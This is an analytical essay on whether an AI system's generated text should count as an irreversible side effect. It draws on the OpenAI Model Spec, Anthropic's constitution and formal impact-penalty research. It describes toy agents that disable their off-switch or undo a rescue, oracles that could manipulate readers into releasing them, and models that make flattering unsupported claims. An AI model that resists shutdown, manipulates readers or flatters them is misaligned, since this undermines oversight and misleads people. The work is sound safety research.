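# Whether generated text should count as an irreversible action in AI safety frameworks

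## The question and how current safety documents treat text

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer or a group of researchers sets out how an AI system should behave. Such frameworks commonly include an instruction to avoid actions that nobody can undo, or to check with a person before taking them. The usual examples are deleting files, making payments and sending messages, while ordinary written answers seldom come up. Generated text means any wording a model outputs, such as a chat reply, an email, a post or a document. The question is whether it can also count as an irreversible action, and if so, from what moment.

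Whether generated text is irreversible depends a good deal on timing. In a hypothetical case, a woman who has just moved to a town asks an AI system which pharmacy to use, and the reply includes the false sentence "The pharmacist on Mill Street lost her licence for forging prescriptions."

The model has *generated* the text once the words exist in a computer's memory, where nobody has seen them and a program can still delete them. The system has *delivered* it once it appears on the woman's screen. She has *read* it once she has understood it. She has *relied on* it once she acts on the belief that it is true, for example by moving her prescriptions to a shop across town. She has *passed it on* once she repeats it to a neighbour or posts it in a local group. After that, there are copies that neither she nor the company behind the system can reach.

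In practice, text sometimes skips a stage. People forward things they have not read, and software can act on a model's output without any reader. Other text never leaves the first stage. OpenAI (2025) explains in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that some of them work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought, which users do not see except perhaps in summary. If the false sentence appears there but not in the final answer, it does the pharmacist no harm.

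Changes also differ in how far they can be undone. A change is *reversible* if the agent or its user can restore the earlier state in full, as when a person moves an archived email back to the inbox. It is *compensable* if nobody can restore the earlier state but a further act can make the outcome acceptable with a limited loss, as when a traveller cancels a wrongly booked flight and the airline keeps a fee. It is *irreversible* if neither remedy is available, as when someone deletes the only copy of a photograph.

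Most of the dispute about text concerns the middle term, "compensable". Deleting a sentence before anyone sees it restores everything. Once the woman has read it, full restoration is impossible, because no operator can edit her memory. The only remedy left is to send a correction that identifies the error and gives the right information. The original message is compensable if the correction makes things acceptable for both the woman who asked and the pharmacist. Otherwise, it is irreversible.

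### The Model Spec and its list of side effects

A chat model takes in a conversation and produces the next message. A tool-using agent is the same sort of model, but it can also call programs such as a browser, a mail account, or a file system. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a current example. Dots are always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. OpenAI runs a separate check before they act.

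Safety rules about irreversible steps arrived with the agents. In September 2025, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record, the company added to the Model Spec a principle headed "Control and communicate side effects". A side effect is a change an agent makes to the world that its task did not require. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells the assistant to minimise side effects, "especially irreversible ones", and gives eight examples:

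- direct spending, such as buying tickets
- sending emails
- deleting files on a user's computer
- modifying external documents
- passing a user's private details to a tool as part of a request
- widening access to systems or data
- handing work over to another agent
- generating tokens, the words and word fragments in which a model's output comes

OpenAI includes generated text, last on its list, because it "may technically consume the user's time and money". The false sentence about the pharmacist consumes as much of both as a true sentence of the same length.

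Two of the other entries concern text more directly. An email is text that reaches someone outside the conversation, and the entry on sensitive data concerns text alone. In OpenAI's example, a user gives a social security number and an income to find out about a tax credit, and the agent opens a web page whose address contains both figures. The only possible harm is that a stranger learns them, and no later request can make the stranger forget. OpenAI therefore already accepts that text can be a side effect worth preventing, at least when it goes out through a tool.

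The difference between writing text and calling a tool is smaller than it looks. Under the Model Spec's technical definitions, everything an assistant produces is a message, and a message can have a field for its recipient. To call a tool, the model generates a message with the tool's name in that field. OpenAI warns that tool calls can have effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse", and gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples. A model that writes the pharmacist sentence to the woman and a model that mails it to every household in town are both generating text. Their messages differ in the recipient and in what the surrounding software does with them.

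The model also can't always tell where its text will go. When a developer builds an application on OpenAI's models, the assistant "has no way of knowing" whether there is an end user apart from the developer, or how its messages relate to what that user sees. A developer can connect the model's replies to a public web page, so that the model publishes text without making a tool call. Any rule that checks for irreversible effects only at tool calls would miss this case.

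OpenAI did consider cases like the pharmacist's. Its overview of risks lists wrong medication dosages under "execution errors", along with inaccurate, potentially damaging information about a person that social media may amplify. The first remedy it offers is controlling side effects, ahead of avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. But the side-effects principle itself never returns to such cases. Read charitably, OpenAI wants agents to be careful about what they do and chat replies to be accurate and candid about doubt. That is sensible, but accuracy rules affect how often false sentences appear and don't address what anyone can do about them afterwards.

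### What changed in October 2026

The October 2025 wording is no longer current. OpenAI's release notes for December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to the side-effects principle; those revisions dealt mainly with teenagers and, in August, with false premises and the model's account of its own limits. In a March 2026 explainer, OpenAI still described the task in agentic settings as "carefully controlling real-world side effects". The larger revision came on 29 October 2026. OpenAI introduced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, writing that models now "take more consequential actions in the world". The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), lists revised guidance on side effects among the changes.

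The clearest change is that OpenAI moved the side-effects principle from root level to user level in its ranking of instructions by authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation, but a user can explicitly set aside a user-level one. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and quotes the changelog entry for the move. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but reports an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it made no functional difference because users could already authorise so much.

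That seems right for spending and file deletion, since the money and files are usually the user's own. Text about other people is a harder case. The 2025 version asks for approaches that disturb non-users as little as possible, and the pharmacist is a non-user. She is not in the conversation, so she cannot agree to a waiver. Root-level rules may give her some protection. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's explanation of what those rules are for now puts more weight on exposing private information and breaking the law, and some false statements about people are unlawful.

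It is unclear whether the new version counts ordinary replies as irreversible actions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the side-effects guidance as expanded and says that harm minimisation, one of the five values, includes an account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. It is easy to foresee that a newcomer will believe what she reads about a pharmacist, so the value would cover that case if a reply is an action. But neither Newsroom America nor the release note mentions any change in how OpenAI treats replies as such.

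One rule that stayed at root level requires the model to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test. Mowshowitz objects that the rule should cover all effects, since a model that treats its side effects as real must treat its direct effects as real too. This objection is stronger for text than for the simulations Mowshowitz had in mind. The user asked for a reply, so its appearance on her screen is a direct effect, which the rule doesn't cover. Only the harm to the pharmacist is a side effect, and a model that looks for unrequested changes to files and accounts will find none.

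### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's approach to its Claude models starts from harm rather than from tools. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude and is used in its training. It lists Claude's actions, the artifacts it produces and its statements together as things that can do harm, and it treats reversibility as one factor in how severe a harm is. This puts a deleted file and a false sentence on the same scale. A sentence that permanently drives away a pharmacist's customers would be a serious harm, while a wrong release date for a film would do almost none, even though its reader cannot unread it either.

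The advice on pausing is narrower. It concerns autonomous work, where a mistake can spread before anyone notices, and identifies the moment before a destructive step as the time when waiting for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. A chat reply is hardly a destructive step in the sense intended, so the advice on pausing leaves out statements, even though they count fully when Claude weighs harm.

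This is less inconsistent than it may seem. Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, and keep rules for cases such as those where errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical. They also insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. Requiring a pause before every statement that might do lasting harm would be a fixed rule that reduces helpfulness, and they want to use such rules sparingly.

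The label "irreversible" would therefore have different effects in the two documents, and applying it to text would require much more of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. If OpenAI classified replies as irreversible, its standing instructions for irreversible steps would apply to them: back up the current state beforehand, try a dry run, and document how to reverse the action. If Anthropic did so, one of several considerations would carry more weight.

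### Visible and recoverable, or impossible to unread

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a clear case for not classing replies as irreversible actions. It describes compliance bias, the incentive for agents to go ahead even when they lack the information, evidence or authority to do so safely. To explain the danger, it contrasts chatbot failures with agent failures. A chatbot's failures are informational, such as bad advice, an invented fact or a misunderstood question. They are "visible and recoverable" because the user notices the error and corrects the model or discards the answer, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. An agent's failure is operational. It has altered a record, submitted a form or triggered a payment, and better wording in the next message will not restore the earlier state.

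In one case they take from Microsoft's AI Red Team, which looks for ways systems fail, someone asks a human-resources agent for advice on managing an employee's underperformance, and the agent dismisses the employee. If the agent had only advised dismissal, the advice might have been just as bad, but the employee would have kept the job unless a manager acted on it. The strongest reason on this side is that text for human review leaves the decision with a human.

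Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that agents work in many steps, so an early wrong assumption shapes everything after it. They write that a chatbot can hedge, while an agent that has already taken three actions cannot. Their remedy, "informed abstention", is a pause that blocks the next tool call, identifies what is missing and has the agent ask, verify or hand over. In a preliminary evaluation across 144 scenarios and seven model families, enforcing such pauses blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions and left the agents usable in 75 to 92 per cent of the scenarios in which they did have authority to act. The evaluation did not test the paper's passing claim that chat errors are recoverable.

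The assertion depends on the reader noticing the mistake. The newcomer in the example cannot, since the false sentence looks exactly like the true ones around it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research in which models tailored their answers to a user's apparent preferences, even when that meant making unsupported claims, and a reader is least likely to catch an error that suits her. The assertion also depends on the reader being the person the error would hurt. Here she is not, and the pharmacist cannot correct the error because she will never see the conversation.

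Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian list a deleted record, a submitted form, a committed transaction and "a sent message" among the acts that are hard or impossible to reverse. Because a sent message is text, their list in effect distinguishes words that a person reviews first from words that go straight to their destination. This is a better distinction than the one they state, between words and deeds. It also classes a reply on an automated public web page as dangerous, even though no tool call is involved.

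The opposing position is that nobody can unread a text. Its best argument is that reading changes the reader. A backup can reverse the deletion of a file because only the disk changed, but deleting a sentence from a screen doesn't reverse its effect on someone who has read it. Even a perfect correction reaches a woman after she has already had the thought that her local pharmacist might be a forger. This argument doesn't depend on whether the system used a tool, so it applies to both the chat reply and the email.

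Taken literally, though, the argument is too broad. Nobody can unread an accurate weather forecast or a soup recipe. If reading alone makes a text irreversible, then nearly everything a chat model does is an irreversible action, and advice to be especially careful with irreversible actions no longer identifies which actions need extra care.

A defender can argue instead that the harm lasts, rather than the memory. That is much more plausible, but it is a different kind of claim, because it turns on questions of fact and no longer treats reading as a special stage. Whether the pharmacist's loss lasts depends on how well corrections work, whether the woman acted before one arrived, and how many people she told.

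The two sides disagree less about the nature of text than about what ordinary readers do between reading a sentence and relying on it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian are close to right about chat if readers usually check what they read, or usually have time to hear the correction. Otherwise, a chat reply resembles the sent message on their own list.

### Three questions, often run together

Part of the difficulty is that "text is an irreversible action, so hold it back" compresses three separate claims.

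Generating text is surely an action in a minimal sense, because the model produces one string when it could have produced another, and consequences follow. The Model Spec's message format includes a marker for whether the assistant "would like to stop taking actions and yield control", which makes most sense if the messages before that point are actions. But calling text an action does little to settle whether it is irreversible, since some actions can be undone. For example, saving a draft is an action, and the user can delete the draft.

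Whether generated text is irreversible depends on the stage it has reached and who would have to undo it. OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can reverse by itself to steps that need further effort from the user. By that standard, text quickly becomes harder to reverse. The system can discard a sentence by itself before delivering it, but may need the user's help afterward. Once the user has shared the sentence, the system needs the cooperation of unidentified people. Researchers who label an agent's tools by reversibility are studying the same question for a narrower set of actions.

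A gate is a check that a text must pass before it moves to its next stage, such as the approval prompt that asks a user to confirm an email. Whether a text needs a gate is a separate question from whether it is reversible, though people tend to treat the first as settled once they have settled the second. A misspelt street name in a message that somebody has read can't be recalled, but preventing it isn't worth a second's delay. A large payment may be refundable and still deserve a check, because refunds are slow and the sum is large. The decision to use a gate should depend on how likely the text is to be wrong, how much loss would remain after the best available correction, and the burden of the check itself, including the harm of withholding a good answer, which Askell and Carlsmith stress.

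Reversibility affects only the second of these three quantities, but it also affects where a gate could be placed. The precautions OpenAI recommends before an irreversible step include backing up the earlier state and doing a dry run. A reader's mind can't be backed up, but writing a draft is equivalent to a dry run, so a gate could be placed between drafting the text and delivering it.

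## Formal theory: side-effect penalties applied to a message

OpenAI's guidance on side effects gives no way of measuring them. Researchers in reinforcement learning have been trying to develop one for about ten years. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, a number that its designer assigns to outcomes. Designers leave out things that matter. For example, a robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase on the shortest path. Researchers hoped to find a general penalty for disturbing the world that would protect the vase without the designer having to specify it.

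A side-effect penalty has to be exact enough for a computer to calculate, so anyone can replace the vase with a message and work out the penalty.

### What the penalty compares

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treat the environment as a set of states, each a complete description of how things stand at one moment. The agent's actions move the environment from one state to another, and after each action the agent receives:

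task reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state)

The designer sets β, which should be large enough that the penalty outweighs the few steps a robot saves by walking through a vase, but small enough that it doesn't outweigh the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. The designer also chooses the baseline and the measure of deviation, and those two choices cause most of the problems.

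The obvious baseline, the starting state, fails wherever things change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time, where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats, the starting state can't be restored, so an agent penalized for every departure from that state takes the sushi off the belt.

The *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, avoids this. The customer would have eaten anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for the meal. But this baseline creates a different problem, called offsetting. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would now be broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent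 receives a penalty at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

An assistant can do the same with words. Suppose it earns a reward for warning the newcomer that a pharmacy has moved. Under the inaction baseline she would not know this, so the assistant is penalised for as long as she does. Once it has the reward, it can best reduce further penalties by convincing her that the warning was a mistake.

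The *stepwise inaction baseline* removes that incentive by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is then penalized once for each change, when it makes the change. But this baseline misses delayed effects. When an agent sets a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, skipping the latest action would no longer save it. Krakovna and colleagues fix this with inaction rollouts, which run both branches forward with the agent idle and compare what happens in each. Rollouts matter a good deal for messages, which usually take effect while the sender is doing nothing.

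### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of deviation is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more without further penalty.

Relative reachability looks at every state instead of one. Let R(x; y) stand for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. With discounting, R is γ raised to the number of steps on the best route, where γ is slightly below 1. Without discounting, and where actions have certain results, R is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The deviation is then:

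the average, over all states y, of max(R(baseline; y) − R(current; y), 0)

The measure is the average, across all states, of how much harder each one has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they don't offset the losses.

Krakovna and colleagues trained a simple learning agent for 10,000 episodes under each combination of baseline and measure, tuning β separately each time. They averaged the scores from 20 runs, on a scale from 0 (the bad behaviour) to 1 (the desired one). With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability scored 0 on the sushi board. With the inaction baseline, its discounted form scored 0 on the vase board, where the agent put the vase back. On a third board, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The simple measure scored 0 there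 with every baseline, while relative reachability scored close to 1, because a box in a corner cuts off many more states than a box the agent can still push. The discounted form passed on all three boards only with the stepwise baseline.

Krakovna and colleagues present these toy problems as a proof of concept. The exact calculation compares every pair of states, which is feasible on a small board but not in an environment as large as a town.

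### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals rather than states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, extra reward functions that it isn't paid to pursue. Before each action the agent estimates how much it could earn on each auxiliary goal after taking the action, and how much after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is:

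the sum, over all auxiliary goals, of |attainable value after the action − attainable value after doing nothing|

The agent divides this sum by the total value attainable after doing nothing, so that the units of reward don't matter. It then multiplies the result by a constant and subtracts the product from its ordinary reward.

The designer doesn't know the correct goal, but smashing expensive equipment gets in the way of most goals, probably including the correct one. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore tend to stay able to pursue the correct one. Turner and colleagues normally generated 30 auxiliary goals at random, and found that as few as five were enough to prevent side effects.

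The absolute value bars in the formula mean that the penalty counts increases in what the agent can attain as well as decreases. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply when an agent disables its off-switch. An agent due for shutdown can't achieve anything afterwards, so disabling the switch raises what it can attain on almost every goal.

The tests used five boards, on which the agent had to reach its goal without shoving a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling an off-switch, rescuing a vase only to put it back, or blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Attainable utility preservation passed all five. Relative reachability, which Turner and colleagues ran with the inaction baseline, failed on the off-switch and the vase. When they changed their own method to count only decreases, the agent disabled the switch. When they gave it the inaction baseline, the agent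 put the vase back. They expect that relative reachability would also pass every test with their baseline and a penalty that also counted increases, so the difference in results came mostly from these design choices and only slightly from whether the method measured reachable states or attainable goals.

Both methods measure what the *agent* can still do. That is a reasonable proxy for side effects when the agent and its owner want to use the same room, but an odd one for a sentence about a pharmacist, which can do harm while barely affecting the agent's own options.

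### A message with four states

Suppose the assistant sends the false sentence about the Mill Street pharmacist as an email. The message can be unsent, delivered but unread, read and believed, or read and corrected, and the assistant can leave it in any of these states for any length of time. It can recall the email until the woman reads it, after which it can send a correction instead. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that the assistant also controls when she reads the email, say by sending a notification, and that once corrected, she never goes back to believing the false sentence.

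Here is relative reachability without discounting, against the baseline of an unsent message:

| State of the message | States the assistant can still reach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unsent | All four | 0 |
| Delivered but unread | All four | 0 |
| Read and believed | Read and believed; read and corrected | 2/4 |
| Read and corrected | Read and corrected | 3/4 |

Delivery adds no penalty because the message can still be recalled. Reading it makes two of the four states unreachable. The correction then makes a third unreachable, the state in which the woman believes the false sentence, so the penalty goes up. Discounting barely changes this. With γ at 0.99, the penalties after reading and after the correction are about 0.50 and 0.74.

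The result doesn't depend on using four states. Without discounting, any state the assistant can reach after a remedy was already reachable before it, because the assistant could apply the remedy first. So no remedy can lower the relative reachability penalty against a fixed baseline, and a remedy that makes any state unreachable must raise it. A reversible change incurs no penalty, even if the agent never reverses it. A compensable change incurs the same penalty as an irreversible one that makes the same states unreachable.

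The stepwise baseline helps less than one might expect, because it compares correcting the woman with leaving her alone. Correcting her keeps one state open instead of two, so the correction receives a penalty of 1/4 and silence receives none. A large enough reward for honest corrections would outweigh the penalty, but someone would have to think of corrections in advance, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

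More realistically, the woman reads the email some time after it arrives, say one step later. A stepwise comparison without rollouts then misses the harm. Sending incurs no penalty because the email can still be recalled at that moment, and reading incurs none because she would have read it even if the assistant had skipped its latest action. The same problem arises with the vase on the conveyor belt, and inaction rollouts fix it in the same way. They compare sending the email and then doing nothing with doing nothing and leaving the draft unsent. The woman ends up believing a falsehood only in the first case, so sending incurs a penalty of γ/2, or 0.495 when γ is 0.99. The penalty applies while the assistant can still choose not to send, even though the loss happens later, when she reads the email. If any result in this literature supports a check between drafting and delivery, this one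 does.

Attainable utility preservation gives the same pattern. This example uses four auxiliary goals, each with a reward of 1 for every step the message spends in one of the four states, and the assistant again controls when the woman reads. At the discount of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty before scaling is about 4 for sending, 499 for reading and 250 for correcting. Nearly all of the 250 comes from the goal of keeping the woman deceived, which the assistant can no longer pursue after the correction. The goal of having her correctly informed adds about 1 more, because the penalty also counts increases in how well the assistant can achieve a goal. Other auxiliary goals would give other figures, but a sum of absolute values is never negative, so the penalty for correcting can never be lower than the zero penalty for doing nothing.

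### What the state description leaves out

All these figures depend on the list of states including what the woman has read. If the list covers only whether her mailbox contains the message, then with γ at 0.99, leaving the message there incurs a penalty of 0.005. Deleting it restores the starting state and brings the penalty to 0, even if the message has changed what she thinks of her pharmacist.

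The designer determines whether a message counts as irreversible when choosing what the state description includes, before the penalty is calculated. If the description includes readers' memories, nearly every message is irreversible, even a weather forecast, because no series of actions can return a reader to never having seen it. If it leaves memories out, any message the system can delete is reversible.

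It is easy to leave readers out of such lists. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of how language-model agents can change course midway, divides an agent's situation into its epistemic state, meaning its own context and beliefs, and the world state, meaning the changes it has made outside. The agent can always roll back its epistemic state by truncating its context, but the world state is only partly recoverable. Truncating the context deletes the assistant's record of having mentioned Mill Street but doesn't change the woman's memory. Her beliefs would have to count as part of the world state, and a programmer modelling an email agent could easily include only the mailbox. The theory also leaves out the tokens and time an agent consumes, which it treats as sunk costs, whereas OpenAI listed generated text as a side effect because of those costs.

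The baseline is also harder to define for a chat reply than for an email. For an email, the baseline can be that nothing was sent. When a woman has asked a question, doing nothing might mean silence, a refusal, or whatever she would have heard from the next person she asked. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up to relative reachability, says the baseline should represent what happens by default, so that it filters out events the agent didn't cause. If her neighbour was about to tell her the same rumour, the assistant caused little by repeating it. But the paper takes the baseline as given and concedes that in many settings the right one isn't obvious. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), a critical survey, found practical difficulties in choosing the baseline, the measure and the strength of the penalty, as well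 as fundamental problems that no existing method addressed.

### Weighting the states, or choosing what to track

As a fix for future work, Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting each state by how much people value being able to reach it. This does help with the weather forecast. Hardly anyone values being able to return to a state in which the reader hasn't heard tomorrow's weather, so that state gets a tiny weight and the forecast gets a tiny penalty. Weights also stop the penalty from rising when the assistant corrects itself, provided the designer gives no weight to the state in which the woman believes the falsehood.

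However, nonnegative weights can't make a correction lower the penalty. The states that reading the message made unreachable stay unreachable, and the correction makes no others reachable. A negative weight on the false belief would lower the penalty, but a designer who assigns one has already decided that the belief is bad and that the correction fixes it, so the general theory contributes very little.

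Another approach is to track only chosen features of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that a penalty based on a complete description would penalise every action, since any action changes the future "subtly but irreversibly". They propose describing the world with millions or billions of varied variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treating two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them. The penalty is the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any such description.

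For the email, a designer might track whether the woman believes that the pharmacist forged prescriptions. A successful correction returns that variable to its old value, so the false sentence counts as reversible. But this assumes that the correction works, which experiments would have to test. It also ignores whatever the designer didn't track, such as whether she has already moved her prescriptions or told a neighbour. If the designer adds those variables, the message can become irreversible again, for reasons unrelated to memory. I think feature selection is a good way to state a view about what matters, but not a way to discover one.

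Armstrong and Levinstein treat an AI's own messages as impact in the full sense. People might report and discuss even the fact that the AI did something, and this could affect economic policy or the later development of AI. There may then be no penalty setting at which the AI does anything useful without a large impact. They propose an "unsafe output channel", where the AI calculates its penalty with the content of the message taken as given, so that the message itself doesn't count. This blocks the other routes by which the AI might influence the world and concentrates the risk in the text, but they state that it doesn't make the message safe.

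Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep beliefs in the model but remove the agent's reason to steer them. They call part of the state "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate on purpose, and they give a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The agent calculates its reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default action, so it gains nothing by changing anyone's mind. It may still change minds by accident, so the method is safe only where accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable against such effects because people hear from many sides. The method would not protect a newcomer's opinion of a pharmacist she has never met, because she has not heard from many sides and the false sentence was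 accidental.

### Counting other people's futures

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) makes a bigger change by having the agent take into account what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. The agent's final reward includes the others' expected future returns, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" that the designer sets.

They tested this in Craft-World, a board modelled on Minecraft, where two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In a version where both agents act at once, an agent with a coefficient below about 0.011 left with the key. It scored −24, and the other agent, unable to finish, scored −123. With a slightly higher coefficient, it returned the key before leaving, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's to −33. With a coefficient above 1, it let the other agent go first.

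This method includes the pharmacist's future in the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that her future is worth 10 before the email, 2 once the newcomer believes it, and 9 after a correction. One formula in *Be Considerate* credits the agent with the lower of the initial and final values, so that it has no incentive to improve on the starting point. None of the three figures exceeds the initial 10, so the formula leaves them unchanged, and correcting the error is worth 7 times the caring coefficient. The accurate weather forecast incurs no penalty because it leaves nobody worse off. The calculation now counts compensation, which is the rise from 2 to 9, and the remaining 1 is the loss that no correction recovers.

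But the method was built for settings where everyone can see the true state of the world, and a woman who can see that the pharmacist's licence is valid is in no danger from a sentence about it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) drops that assumption. It defines an epistemic side effect as a change to someone's knowledge or beliefs that the agent's objective didn't specify, and gives misinformation as one example. In its version of the method, the value of an outcome to a person depends on both the state of the world and the history of what she has observed.

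The experiments take place in a kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal and a person comes in afterwards. In one, the robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign. The person sees no sign, assumes the floor is dry, slips and loses 10 points. A robot trained with the new reward walks around the sign. A robot trained to care about the person, but to assume that she can see everything, knocks it over, because the floor is equally wet either way. In another experiment, a *true* belief leads to the harm. The person sees food in an open cupboard and eats it without knowing that it has expired. The new method avoided any extra loss to the person in all five experiments.

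The sign is the closest thing to a text in these experiments, and it isn't very different from an email. In the model, a lasting memory is also distinct from a lasting harm. A reader's history of observations only grows, so she never forgets what she has read, but the value of her future, or the pharmacist's, can still recover.

The designer gives up a general measure of irreversibility and instead measures harm to other people, which requires somebody to supply figures like 10, 2 and 9. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how to obtain realistic figures, and that different people's rewards may not share a scale. Klassen and colleagues wrote the possible human policies by hand. They also point out that their reward can't penalise a false belief directly, only the losses that follow from it. If the newcomer thinks the pharmacist is a forger but nobody's prospects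 suffer, the measured harm is zero, which some people would find unacceptable.

### Answers that earn reward only when nobody reads them

One line of formal work treats an answer as an act from the start. It studies oracles, which are AIs that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) observe that even a perfectly sealed oracle can affect the world through its answers. They assume the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead people to release the oracle and release would bring it the highest reward.

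Their counterfactual oracle answers questions about quantities that a machine can check later, such as a share price in three months. With a small probability, an *erasure event* occurs, in which nobody ever reads the answer and an automatic system waits for the true value, then rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle receives no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected reward for an honest expectation, such as −(F − o)². Since the oracle receives no reward when people read its answer, it has nothing to gain from influencing them. Its best answer is its estimate of what F would be if nobody saw the prediction.

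Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did read them, each profit became 70 per cent of its original value plus 60 per cent of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the unread forecasts but stayed above zero for the published ones. The only published forecast that would come true for that company is 10.5 (70 per cent of 6 plus 60 per cent of 10.5), so a forecaster that is accurate and knows people will read its forecast is partly choosing the company's profit.

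This design treats reading as the important boundary among the five stages of a text, because an answer is harmless until it reaches a reader and becomes an intervention. But the design changes only the oracle's motive, not the effect of its answers. People still read most of them, and the company still earns 7.8. An honest mistake about the pharmacist would still reach the newcomer. The design also needs questions with checkable answers. If an answer is erased, users mustn't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's reply.

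*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) keeps the idea, but the erasure happens only inside the world the oracle uses for planning. It also notes that when people ask about future dangers, they want self-negating prophecies, which are warnings that turn out false because somebody read them. The whole purpose of a warning is therefore to have an irreversible effect on the reader. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) still lists this feedback, in which advice changes the outcome it was meant to inform, among the basic problems with oracles.

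Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, restricts the oracle's answers to a list that people have judged safe, in the extreme case only "yes" and "no". An assistant that could reply to the newcomer only with the name of a pharmacy could not have written the sentence about forged prescriptions, but it also could not have told her the opening hours.

### Impact measures for language models

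Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies these penalties to language models, and that work concerns code, tools and payments rather than readers. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces concern about side effects to relative reachability and notes that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly raised it when evaluating finished systems. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that an agent triggers an unsafe outcome before its task ends. Its examples of irreversible actions are deleting a database and wiring a payment.

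Overman and Bayati (2026) propose the closest descendant of attainable utility preservation in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the auxiliary goals with scores from a panel of overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules. An overseer can use any numerical score, so one could in principle estimate how a message will affect its readers. Their tests used software tasks and text-based games. They also distinguish agents from single-turn assistants by saying that agents "can take actions with causal impact". This assumes that a single-turn assistant's text is not such an action, which is the point in dispute.

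*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested an explicit side-effect penalty on language-model agents that do each other favours, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. That team is in much the same position as the pharmacist. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among risky favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also did fewer favours overall, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5. With an automatic check that traced broken tests to the exact code responsible, harm fell to 20.7 per cent and favours rose to 87 per cent. That check relies on software tests that fail when an agent breaks something, and an assistant receives no comparable signal when a woman in another part of town moves her prescriptions because of what it wrote.

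## Studies that classify agent actions by whether they can be undone

Builders of tool-using agents seldom have the world model needed to calculate a side-effect penalty, so in 2026 several groups instead labeled actions in advance by how far they could be undone. The software can check the label before the agent acts. Most of these schemes cover sent email, but they classify it differently.

### One email, five schemes

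*Revisable by Design* adds a fourth class, idempotent actions, to reversible, compensable and irreversible ones. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. Because the theory is about users who change their minds midway, a further action counts as compensation if it leaves the world in a state acceptable under the user's revised instructions. A sent email is compensable in this scheme because the agent can send a correction, even though no planner can unsend the email.

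The label affects what the agent can still do for its user. If new instructions conflict with a compensable action, the agent has to compensate for that action, and no algorithm can avoid this. If they conflict with an irreversible action, the agent can't fully carry them out.

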